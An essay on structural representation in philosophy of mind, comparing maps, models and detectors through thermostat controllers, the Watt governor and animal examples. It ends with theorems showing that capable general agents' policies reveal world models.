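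The answer is to change the maze as well as the map. Suppose a maze has five corridors, each a metre long. Two lead from the start to the food through junction A, and the other three lead there through junctions B and C. The experimenter can remove the link between A and the food from the rat's map, and can also block the real corridor with a wall that the rat cannot see until it reaches A.

| Link from A to the food in the rat's map | Corridor from A to the food | Distance the rat runs | Shortest route |
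|---|---|---|---|
| present | open | 2 m | 2 m |
| removed | open | 3 m | 2 m |
| present | blocked | 5 m | 3 m |
| removed | blocked | 3 m | 3 m |

In the third case, the rat runs to A, comes back and then takes the long way round. Removing the link from the map lengthens the rat's route by a metre in the open maze but shortens it by two metres in the blocked one. Mere damage to the map would not help the rat in either maze. So we need to know the maze to predict whether a change to the map will help or harm the rat. We can predict success in all four cases from whether the map matches the maze, since the rat takes the shortest route whenever its map is right.

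Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that changing an animal's internal map changes what the animal does, but whether it succeeds also depends on the world in which it acts. Woodward's account requires a causal relation to be systematic and to hold across a wide range of background conditions. The match between map and world is related to success in this way, but the map's structure alone is not.

This is a good test, but the rat experiment is imaginary. In the recordings Shea relies on, place cells often fire in sequences that precede the routes they correspond to. We would expect this if rats plan with the map, but also if another part of the brain chose the route and the sequences merely followed from that choice. Altering the sequences and watching where the rat goes would help distinguish these possibilities.

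### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Passing the test of changing both sides together isn't enough to make something a model, because a door key passes it too. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, and if a locksmith alters both to fit each other, it still works. But a key does not represent a lock. Gładziejewski uses this example to explain why a representation needs more than a useful resemblance. He proposes four conditions:

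- **Resemblance.** The structure of the vehicle matches the structure of its target, at least in part, and the vehicle needs this match to do its job.
- **Action guidance.** Another part of the system, the *consumer*, uses the vehicle to act in a way that suits the target. In Cummins's car, the consumer is the steering wheel.
- **Decouplability.** The vehicle can guide action without causal contact with its target.
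- **Error detection.** The system can detect when the vehicle is wrong.

*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* notes that a popular way to distinguish representations from mere links in a causal chain is to require some independence from the stimulus. Gładziejewski distinguishes two degrees of this independence. The groove in the car is *weakly decouplable* because neither it nor the steering wheel has any contact with the track, although the car as a whole does. A *strongly decouplable* representation can guide action even when the whole system has no contact with the target. Gładziejewski imagines a car that contains a miniature car and track, which it uses to try out differently shaped grooves before it sets off. He requires only weak decouplability, which is less demanding than Grush's offline use.

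The car could detect errors in two ways. It could count how often it bumps into the walls, and go back to its miniature track to choose another groove after too many bumps. Or it could measure its distance from the walls with sensors and compare the readings with those from the miniature run. The second method can reveal a mistake before the car hits anything.

Gładziejewski takes this condition from Mark Bickhard, who argued that no organism can compare its representations with the world from the outside. But an organism can notice that an action has failed and treat the failure as a sign that the representation guiding the action was wrong.

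Together, the four conditions are meant to guarantee that a part works enough like an ordinary map to count as a representation. Gładziejewski does not offer them as a definition, so something that fails one might still be a representation. He thinks Grush's emulators meet all four.

### How a model can be wrong

A theory of models has to explain how a model can be wrong about its target. Resemblance alone cannot explain this, because if the groove were about whatever it resembled, it could never be wrong. A groove badly shaped for this track would be a perfect groove for some other one. For Gładziejewski, the groove is wrong when the track the car is on differs from the kind of track on which the groove would guide the car successfully.

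A bare correlation has no such pair to compare. The electricity meter in an electrically heated house runs faster in cold weather. It also runs fast if the owner spends a warm day baking, which weakens its correlation with the weather. But the fast reading isn't an error about the weather, because nothing in the house uses the meter to find out how cold it is.

The possibility of error distinguishes models from mere correlates, but not from detectors that have a function. A vervet that gives the eagle call when a harmless bird flies over has made a mistake, even though the call is not part of a map. A state can be wrong because of how it is used, whether or not it has structure. Structure allows it to be partly wrong. A street map can be right about most of a town and wrong about one bridge, so a traveller who gets lost there can correct that part of the map and keep the rest.

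Ramsey considers the possibility of misrepresentation part of what people ordinarily mean by representation. That possibility is also part of what makes representations useful in explanations, because a false representation can account for a failure even when the rest of the system works properly.

### Resemblance in A, B and C

Controller A's switch guides the heater, but it fails most of the other conditions because the room continuously controls its state. Alex Morgan has argued that even a thermostat relies on a structural match. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the relations between a detector's states play no causal role.

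C does much better. Under its equation, each estimate m leads to the next as one room temperature leads to another. To test whether C's control depends on this match, we can change the outside temperature in the equation and the real one separately. When both are 10 degrees or both are 5, the room settles at 20. It settles near 17 with 10 in the equation and 5 outside, and near 23 with 5 in the equation and 10 outside. Each degree of mismatch makes the room a little over half a degree too warm or too cold. Changing the number in the equation can therefore help or harm, just as removing a link from the rat's map can.

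The estimate also guides the heater, with or without the thermometer, so C meets the second and third conditions. It meets the fourth only in part, because it uses the late readings to adjust m but never to correct the equation.

The table of 4,221 predictions would probably pass as well. Shea objects to look-up devices that link each symbol to a response, whereas this table links temperatures and commands to further temperatures. Its entries are separate, as are the links between place cells, but together the entries form a structure that matches how the room changes, and C would succeed because of that match.

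B's running total z is harder to classify. Its resting values are evenly spaced, like the outside temperatures they correspond to, though they run in the opposite order. It guides the heater, and its success depends on the weather. A total of 1.5 is right when the outside temperature is 5 degrees, but at 10 degrees it would bring the room to 25 if B did not correct it. It can also guide the heater without the thermometer, and B corrects its errors more fully than C does. At first glance, z meets all four conditions.

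The main doubt is about resemblance. Shea discusses a similar case, the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees where to find nectar. Similar dances stand for similar directions, so the dances are *organised*. But a bee follows one dance without comparing it with others, so Shea does not count the dances as structural representations. The heater likewise uses only the current value of z. However, B relies on the order of z's values, because it finds the right one by moving up or down through neighbouring values. If someone rewired the heater so that a larger total no longer meant more heat, the search would fail. The structure therefore helps B find the right value, but the heater doesn't use the structure after that.

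It is also possible that z does not describe anything, because it is a command to the heater. Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if the system can decouple it from particular behaviours. B's total is used only to set the heat. An engineer could give it another use by wiring it to a lamp that comes on when z exceeds 1.5, as a warning that it is colder than 5 degrees outside. The number would then also serve as a report on the weather, although B would still calculate it in the same way.

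The pair of numbers that lets a controller cancel a daily temperature cycle is a clearer example of a structural representation, because the numbers must change in the same pattern as the day's temperatures. The 20-step oscillator that fails on a 24-step day would succeed on a 20-step day, so success depends on whether the oscillator's period matches the length of the day.

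## The view that models and detectors do not differ in kind

Defenders of structural representation want to count C's equation as a model, but not A's switch. Sceptics doubt that anyone can draw this line, for one of two reasons. Some think that a controller can control a plant closely without representing it at all. Others grant that maps and models represent things, but argue that detectors represent things in the same way.

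### Does the Watt governor represent anything?

The steam engines that drove eighteenth-century mills had to turn at a steady speed, although the steam pressure and the load kept changing. James Watt's governor consists of an upright spindle geared to the engine's flywheel, with two hinged arms that each carry a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so when the arms rise, the valve lets less steam through and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens.

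In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary governor that works by calculation. The calculating governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, work out how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again. It would need a symbol for the speed, or it would have nothing to compare. Watt's governor goes through no such steps. If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and ω the speed of the spindle, the arms move according to

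acceleration of θ = ω² sin θ cos θ - (g/l) sin θ - friction

The engine's speed affects how the angle's motion changes, but it does not determine the angle. The angle in turn affects how the speed changes, through the valve. Van Gelder called this relation *coupling*.

Coupling is more than correlation, because the arms and the engine each affect the other. At a steady speed the arms settle at the angle θ where cos θ = g/(lω²). If they are half a metre long, the angle is 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns. If someone disconnects a heavy machine, the engine may speed up from 50 to 60 turns before the arms have had time to move. The arms are then still at 44 degrees, the angle for the old speed, and by the time they have risen the valve is already slowing the engine. Angle and speed match exactly only when nothing is changing. Van Gelder concluded that "represents" is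 too crude a word for this relation, and that the equations explain everything the governor does without any mention of representation. He suggested that minds might work more like the governor than like a computer.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the flywheel. The speed cannot move a valve directly, so the spindle and arms turn it into a position, which can. The valve then responds to the angle in place of the speed. The angle still stands for the speed despite the lag, just as a slow thermometer still measures temperature.

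*Representation II*, slides for one of Bechtel's courses, accepts that on this account representations are "nearly ubiquitous", because any control system needs information about its plant. Representations are then not special to thinking, though the slides add that neuroscientists use the word just as freely. Grush uses "representation" only for what a system can run offline, and calls the rest "presentations". The slides suggest that the two might be connected. If a system took a presentation offline, the presentation's existing causal links would help to explain what it stands for.

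Bechtel seems right that a state can represent something it is coupled to. C's estimate and the room's temperature keep affecting each other, and the estimate still represents the temperature. Van Gelder showed that we can explain the governor without the word "represents", but this doesn't show that the governor represents nothing. However, if the arm angle represents the engine's speed, as Bechtel holds, then A's switch represents the cold, and a correlate needs only a use to count as a representation.

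Van Gelder's approach looks stronger where no part plays the role of the arms. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either in phase or out of phase, but above a certain speed they can only keep them in phase. A model of this, which the slides describe, uses the difference in phase, φ, and the function

V = -a cos φ - b cos 2φ

The phase difference moves towards the nearest valley in V. V always has a valley at zero, and it has another at half a cycle as long as b/a is above a quarter. The ratio falls as the fingers speed up, so the second valley disappears. Nothing in the equation stands for a finger. However, according to the slides, this method does not break the system into parts and show how they work together. The equation therefore leaves open whether some part of the brain stands for the fingers.

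### Morgan's argument that detectors are structural representations

The opposite objection starts from Ramsey's claim that map-like structures function as representations and detectors don't. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) takes the most careful definition he can find of each and argues that both definitions apply to the same things.

He takes his definition of structural representations from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. An internal system represents an external one if it is homomorphic to it, if causal influence from the external system sets up and maintains the homomorphism, and if the internal system guides behaviour towards the external one. He takes his definition of detectors from Fred Dretske. A state represents a condition if it depends causally on that condition, and if evolution or learning has given it control over some behaviour because of this dependence.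 Both definitions require a causal link and a use, and they differ only in that Gallistel's also requires a homomorphism.

Morgan argues that detectors also have a structure that matches what they detect. Fruit flies, for example, have neurons whose activity rises and falls with the temperature, so relations between levels of activity match relations between temperatures, as they do in a thermometer. A detector with two states has a simpler match. The oil light on a dashboard distinguishes fewer conditions than the fuel gauge, but it is still a measuring instrument. One objection is that models and detectors still differ in degree, as bald people do from people with hair. Morgan answers that the richness of a match affects how much a state can represent, not whether it represents.

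According to the slides, the warmth receptors in human skin respond most strongly at one temperature and less on either side of it, so two temperatures can produce the same response. They also react to change, which is why tepid water feels colder to a hand that has just been in warm water. Unlike a thermometer's readings, their firing rates do not preserve the order of temperatures. Morgan could use a coarser match instead, such as "firing strongly" with "within a certain warm band", but that comes close to restating that the cell detects something.

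His best example is the circadian clock, the chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel counts it as a structural representation, and Dretske counts it as a detector. One Somalian cavefish, whose ancestors lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a clock with a period of 47 hours. That clock no longer guides behaviour towards anything outside the fish and meets neither definition.

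Requiring offline use doesn't separate models from detectors either. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the coming sunrise, and it keeps doing so for several days in the dark. Its clock therefore works without input from the sun, yet nobody thinks the plant imagines the sunrise. Conversely, cells in the human visual cortex that count as standard examples of detectors seem to become active when people merely picture something. Morgan thinks that detectors and structural representations both represent, and that explaining memory or imagination will take a richer notion than either.

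### Scrambled thermostats and control from within

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a detector's structure may match the world without the detector using that match. Thermostats often contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the thermostat would work just as well, provided that the strip still took a distinct shape at 33 degrees and that this shape still set the furnace correctly. A map, by contrast, would be useless if its towns were in the wrong places.

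They also distinguish structural representations from detectors by where control comes from. Someone who knows a city well may cross it by reacting to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation follows instructions that depend on what the device has stored as well as on the streets. Detectors leave control with the surroundings, as landmarks do, even when the link is indirect. Some bacteria, for example, find water without oxygen using particles that respond to magnetic north, which happens to lie in the same direction. A structural representation changes partly according to its own organisation. In the extreme case, a system without senses could keep up with a changing world because an internal process went through the same changes. Real systems would combine the two, using detectors to correct the internal process when it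 goes wrong.

This answers part of Morgan's case. The fruit fly's neurons and the oil light could still work if their states were scrambled, so their match with the world does not help them work. The plant's clock does need its match, because if its phases came in a different order, the leaves would face the wrong way at sunrise after a night without light to correct them. By these criteria the clock is a structural representation, even though it occurs in a plant. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can accept this because they set a low bar and expect sophisticated thought to need more sophisticated representations.

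### Facchin's smoke detector

Nirshberg and Shapiro argued in 2020 that structural representations and detectors differ in degree and not in kind. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, agrees that either both are representations or neither is. But he argues that if detectors meet the conditions for structural representation, and detectors are only links in a causal chain, then meeting those conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

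He answers the scrambled thermostat by appealing to the order of events. When the temperature passes through three values in turn, the strip has to pass through the three corresponding shapes in the same order, or it will set the furnace wrongly. Control of the furnace therefore depends on this match in timing, which every detector has. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls likewise have to come in the order in which the predators appear.

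This argument seems too weak to show that models and detectors are the same in kind. The shapes can occur in the wrong order only if some shape occurs at the wrong temperature, so the match in timing adds nothing to the fact that each shape matches the temperature when it occurs. Removing a link from the rat's map, by contrast, would disrupt the rat's planning even if each place cell still fired in its proper place. Facchin would answer that being a reliable sign is itself one kind of structural match. But this kind leaves no relation for the rest of the system to use.

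Facchin also describes robots whose detectors meet Gładziejewski's conditions of decouplability and error detection. One robot had to follow a moving target. When it lost contact, a touch sensor that fed its own noisy output back into itself set the robot spinning until it found the target again, so the behaviour began inside the robot. But the noise that started the search did not resemble the target, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that control from within is not enough without a useful resemblance. A better case is a robot that Simon Bovet built from networks of simple detectors. Each network compared the input from one sense with the input it predicted for that sense from the other senses and the motors, and the difference drove the motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, although it had no contact with the reward at the start.

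The toy example is a smoke alarm. Suppose fires in a building also produce heavy fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the detector on the ceiling. An engineer puts a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the detector's switch and the alarm. The longer the fire burns, the more fumes there are and the more charge the capacitor stores. After the fire, the charge keeps the alarm ringing while the fumes clear. The engineer then adds a timer that cuts off the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire, so the system can correct a false alarm. The capacitor now meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, but Facchin says it is only a battery.

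Calling the capacitor a battery explains why the alarm keeps ringing, but not why it stops at the right time. Suppose a fan clears a tenth of the remaining fumes each minute and the capacitor loses a tenth of its remaining charge each minute. Charge and fumes then fall together, and both are down to 48 per cent after seven minutes. If the fan weakens and clears only a twentieth each minute, 70 per cent of the fumes remain when the charge has fallen to 48 per cent, so the alarm stops too early. A capacitor that drained half as fast would fix this, but with the original fan the alarm would ring too long. Whether a change to the capacitor helps therefore depends on the fan, just as the effect of a change to the rat's map depends on the maze. The capacitor is a model of how fumes clear, which shows that a model can be very simple.

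Facchin has a stronger point about the gun's firing pin, Ramsey's example of a detector that represents nothing. If the pin stopped matching the trigger's position, the gun would fire at random. So the pin, like the door key, works because it matches something, but it isn't a representation.

### Artiga's five definitions

Much of this dispute comes from different readings of the word "use". Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* distinguishes them using the example of a cricket. Some bats hunt with ultrasound, and crickets have hearing organs that respond to it. Suppose a cell in such an organ is either on or off, and fires 50 times faster when it is on. This relation between the cell's two states corresponds to a relation between ultrasound and ordinary background noise, so there is a structural match. The cricket escapes the bat because the right state occurs at the right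 time, so in a loose sense it uses the match.

Now imagine injecting the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on, while it still comes on exactly when there is ultrasound. The cricket would escape just as often, so it relies on the states but not on the relation between them. Artiga thinks that Morgan and other critics had the loose sense in mind, while their opponents meant something stricter. He gives five definitions, each of which keeps the demands of the one before:

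| What the definition requires | A mechanism it admits | A mechanism it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system uses the states, and the match explains why they occur at the right times | the cricket's cell | a match that plays no part in success |
| 2. It also uses relations between the states | a bee's learned association | the cricket's cell |
| 3. Some part of it is sensitive to those relations | neurons that fire in step | a bee's learned association |
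| 4. It performs several mathematical operations on the states | matching a view with a stored snapshot | neurons that fire in step |
| 5. It can work offline | the rat's map | snapshot matching |

Definition 2 excludes more than simple detectors. In the part of the brain that first processes sight, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in view, like a map. But if the only benefit of this layout is that it needs fewer long connections, moving a cell without changing its connections would not harm vision, and Definition 2 would exclude the layout.

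A bee that finds nectar in yellow flowers learns to link yellow with food. The link in its brain is useful because yellow and nectar occur together. If a child painted the garden's flowers pink, the bees would learn to link pink with nectar, and would forage badly once the paint was gone. So the relation between a bee's internal states affects how well it forages. But the mechanism may be just two connected detectors, and no other part has to register how strong the connection is.

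The brain processes colour and shape in different places, so when someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. The neurons in the third row may solve this problem. On one hypothesis, cells for yellow and for roundness fire in step when one object has both properties, and other cells detect the coincidence. In an experiment on a macaque, two cells fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, but not when two separate bars did. The code can express only one relation, that two properties belong to the same thing. Animals that match snapshots do more, because they store a view of the place where they found food, calculate how the present view differs from it, and move to reduce the difference.

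### The dilemma, and a view of degrees

Artiga argues that none of the five definitions picks out what defenders of structural representation want, a distinctive class of states that are clearly representations *because* they exploit a structural match. Definitions 1 and 2 are too loose, since they admit detectors or pairs of connected detectors. The other three exclude these, but the match may not be what makes the remaining states representations. Detectors and the rat's map both exploit a match in some sense, but only the map works offline. Working offline means dealing with things that are absent, which is a good reason on its own to speak of representation. So the map seems to count as a representation because of its offline use rather than the match.

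He also doubts that the added conditions belong together. A circadian clock can run for days without light but does not perform a rich set of operations, and a system can perform many operations on its states without going offline. A definition that includes all the conditions may therefore describe only a collection of features.

The argument about offline use has a weakness, which Artiga partly concedes when he says that such use probably requires a structural match. When C's thermometer is unplugged, its estimates stay accurate only because its equation matches the room. An equation for a different room would also run offline, but its estimates would be useless. Offline use is therefore valuable only when there is a structural match, so it is reasonable to define models by both. His point about clustering is harder to answer, because a system can have some of the features without the others.

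If the features that distinguish models from detectors can vary independently, anyone who treats the difference as one of degree has to measure several things. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski name four ways in which structural representations vary: how complex the relations between the states are, how complex the operations on them are, how far the states can function without contact with the world, and how flexibly other parts of the system use them. An experimenter could measure the third by cutting off the input and timing how long the states stay accurate, which would be several days for the plant's clock and no time for the cricket's cell. Each system would then have a profile instead of a place on a single scale, since the clock would score higher than the visual cortex on independence but much lower on complexity.

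### Egan on content as a gloss

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* makes the search for a boundary between models and detectors less urgent. It separates two kinds of content that a theory of the mind may assign to an internal state. *Mathematical content* consists of the numbers or vectors that a mechanism computes with. *Cognitive content* is what we would ordinarily say a state is about, such as an edge or the position of a hand.

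One of her examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching. In their theory, the brain works out where the hand is, subtracts that position from the target's, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. A sailor who knows the way from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure could use the same subtraction to find the course from the ship to the treasure.

Egan then imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact copy correlate with shadows, which are just as useful there for seeing what is where. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this tiresome. A theorist's choice of content depends partly on what the audience wants explained.

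Egan concludes that cognitive content is not part of the theory proper, which consists of the function computed, how the mechanism computes it, and the facts about the normal surroundings that make computing it useful. Content is an *intentional gloss* that connects this theory with the ability the theory has to explain. A state can still misrepresent, but only relative to a task. When someone mistakes a shadow for an edge in poor light, the mechanism computes the same function as always, but computing it no longer helps the person detect edges.

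The facts about the surroundings that Egan keeps in the theory proper would include the match between C's equation and the room. She can therefore agree that C succeeds because of this match, and that changing the equation or the walls would spoil it. She denies only that the mechanism also has one fixed content that some natural relation picks out.

### What the sceptics say of A, B and C

Van Gelder's verdict would depend on how the controllers were built. If A is a bent strip that closes a contact, the strip and the room are coupled like the governor and the engine, and A represents nothing. If A is a program that reads a number and compares it with 20, it works like the calculating governor and contains a symbol for the temperature, though the two versions control the room equally badly. Bechtel would find representations in all three controllers, however they were built.

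A's switch, like the cricket's cell, meets only the first of Artiga's definitions. But the program version of A also holds two states, the reading and the stored target. They stand in a relation, "below", that matches a relation between temperatures, and a part of A is sensitive to it, so the pair meets the third definition. B performs several arithmetical operations on the same pair, so it arguably meets the fourth too. How model-like a controller is therefore depends on which of its states we examine, and an ordinary thermostat meets definitions higher on the list than defenders of structural representation would like.

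C meets all five, since it can also run without its thermometer. For Egan, though, the equation in C is only arithmetic, and it could equally describe a tank that each minute loses a tenth of the water above an outlet 10 centimetres from the bottom. We say that C's estimate is about the room because we want to know how C keeps the room warm. When cold weather leaves the room below its target, C's arithmetic is still correct, and we call the estimate wrong because the heating has failed.

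## Does competence at many goals prove that a model is inside?

An engineer can find C's equation by reading its design. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and its owner may keep those numbers private. But anyone who uses the network can see how well it does its tasks. Some researchers therefore argue that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned a model of how its world works. Grush and the defenders of structural representation ask for something more specific: a part that stands in for the world, or one whose structure the agent exploits.

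In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep sensing it and acting. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model have largely supported his view. But they prove that anyone who knows how a sufficiently general agent would start pursuing certain goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

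### The environment, the goals and the theorem

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states. When the agent acts, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or hot, and has an old heater that often fails to light. If the room is cold and the agent sets the heater to high, the room will be comfortable at the next step with probability 0.7. This 0.7 is one of the environment's *transition probabilities*. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the current state, that it has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other.

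The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

An agent is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history of states and actions. It has a *failure rate* of δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 - δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

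Richens and colleagues take their definition of a *world model* from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. They define it as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose errors stay within a known bound. This is narrower than the usage of researchers who apply the term to a network's record of the *current* state. Even so, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the concept "loosely defined". Richens and colleagues' definition covers what a forward model predicts but does not require any part of the agent to make the predictions.

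The theorem is that the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

For p = 0.7, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is √(0.42/45), or about 0.097, so the estimate lies between about 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same bound if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 451. The bound is less useful for rare events. If p is 0.01, the error at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be 0.021, twice the probability itself, so a capable agent may contain no information about an accident that happens one time in a hundred.

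### Reading a probability from a choice

To estimate the 0.7, an investigator gives the agent a goal that amounts to a bet. The agent has to let the room become cold ten times and set the heater to high each time. A try counts as a success if the room is right at the next step. The agent can achieve the goal in two ways:

- begin by setting the heater to low, and then have at most k successes in the ten tries
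- begin by setting the heater to high, and then have more than k successes.

The opening action serves only to place the bet. After that, the agent can do nothing to improve its chances except keep returning to the cold state and trying again. With p = 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
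| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

The investigator raises k one step at a time and notes when the agent's opening action changes. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, the median number of successes, and dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 before dividing, which gives 0.65. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so a finer estimate requires more tries. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because each try involves two sub-goals and the opening action adds one. The depth of 51 in the earlier calculation allows 25 tries.

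A failure rate of 0.1 would not move the switch. At k = 6, for example, the worse bet wins 35 per cent of the time, but the agent must win at least 58.5 per cent of the time, which is nine tenths of the better bet's 65 per cent. With a failure rate of 0.5, either bet would be good enough at both k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

The investigator needs only the opening action for each bet, so the agent never has to carry out the ten tries. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a world model and a policy. Their algorithm derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

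### Trying it on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more.

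Deeper goals helped only up to a point. The error for agents with 500 steps never fell below 0.155, even at depth 600, probably because the algorithm recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. There are 100 state-action pairs, so 500 steps allow only about five tries of each.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so its guarantee does not apply. The average error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth, as the theorem would suggest. This matters in practice because real agents are unlikely to be reliable at *every* goal of a given depth.

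However, all these agents were built around a model. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The algorithm had no access to those estimates, so its success shows that it can recover a model from behaviour alone. The experiment does not show what the algorithm would recover from an agent built without a model.

### Agents with only immediate goals

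Richens and colleagues prove that when a perfect agent's goals all concern the next step, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability, although they do show which actions are at least as good as others. If the goal is for the room to be right at the next step, the agent needs to know only which setting gives the best chance. It might choose high because high works 70 per cent of the time and low 40 per cent, or because high works 2 per cent of the time and low 1 per cent. The two settings might even be equally good, in which case either choice is perfect whatever the chance is.

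*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this with the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant action can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task needs several coordinated steps. Wentworth's repair of the theorem likewise derives an internal model by adding tasks that the controller learns about only later.

In a forerunner to the 2025 theorem, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximately *causal* model. Coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose the state of a room includes its warmth and whether the window is fogged. An agent that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan perfectly without knowing whether warmth affects fog or fog affects warmth. The agent may need to know which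 affects the other if someone replaces the window.

### Random policies and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never acts at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent randomises, the investigator looks for the k at which it stops favouring "more than k". The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and the investigator learns nothing from its choices. The bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.097 for p = 0.7, 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.1.

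Cifuentes also requires less generality from the agent. The goal "at most 7 successes in 10 tries" includes 968 alternative sequences of successes and failures, but Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "three successes in a row or one failure". If the probability of success, p, is 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, one failure has a probability of 0.3, and four successes in a row have a probability of 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices alone place p between 0.682 and 0.725. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

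The result for hidden states is stranger, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose an agent with no thermometer keeps changing a heater's setting at random forever. Eventually it will have chosen high in a cold room ten times, without knowing when. If it placed the right bet at the start, it is as likely to win as an agent that can measure the temperature. It needs only enough arithmetic to choose the likelier alternative.

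The result depends on defining goals by the environment's real states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because moving at random would waste time.

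The example shows how much of the theorem's strength comes from the goals. An agent that always places the right bet on how often the heater lights must have information about how often it lights, almost by definition. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) make a similar criticism in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, where they call the class of goals unnatural and say that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities.

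Harwood and colleagues study an agent that maximises a single reward instead. If an observer starts with no idea of the environment, learning the best policy gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 probabilities. Writing down the policy, as a list of one action for each state, takes exactly the same number of bits. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a model inside the agent would take, and their result does not require the agent to contain anything beyond that list.

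Nayebi weakens the assumptions in another way, requiring the agent to do well only on average over a set of bets. The recovered probabilities then describe what would follow from each action, but not what would have followed from a different action on a particular occasion. For example, they don't show whether a room that stayed cold this morning with the heater on low would have warmed up on high. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

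### A lookup table that passes

Since the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works, a lookup table can satisfy it. Take an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and bets on 25 tries. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities and 25 thresholds for each, so a designer who knows the environment could list the best opening action for all 50,000 bets. A second table, with at most 400 entries, would give the action to take in each state to get back to any other. An agent that consulted only these two tables would do perfectly on the bets. The proof requires no competence at any other goal, so the algorithm would recover a world model from this agent.

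The 4,221-entry table that could replace C's equation gives the next temperature, but the table of bets takes a goal and gives an action. Nothing in the agent ever produces a predicted state, so on Grush's view the agent has no emulator, even though it contains all the information an emulator would need.

The entries for each transition switch only once, from "more than k" to "at most k", so the designer could shorten the table by storing only the 2,000 switching points. Each switching point divided by 25 is an estimate of a transition probability, so an agent could also use the shorter table for planning. A limit on memory can therefore lead a designer, or perhaps a training process, to something more like a model.

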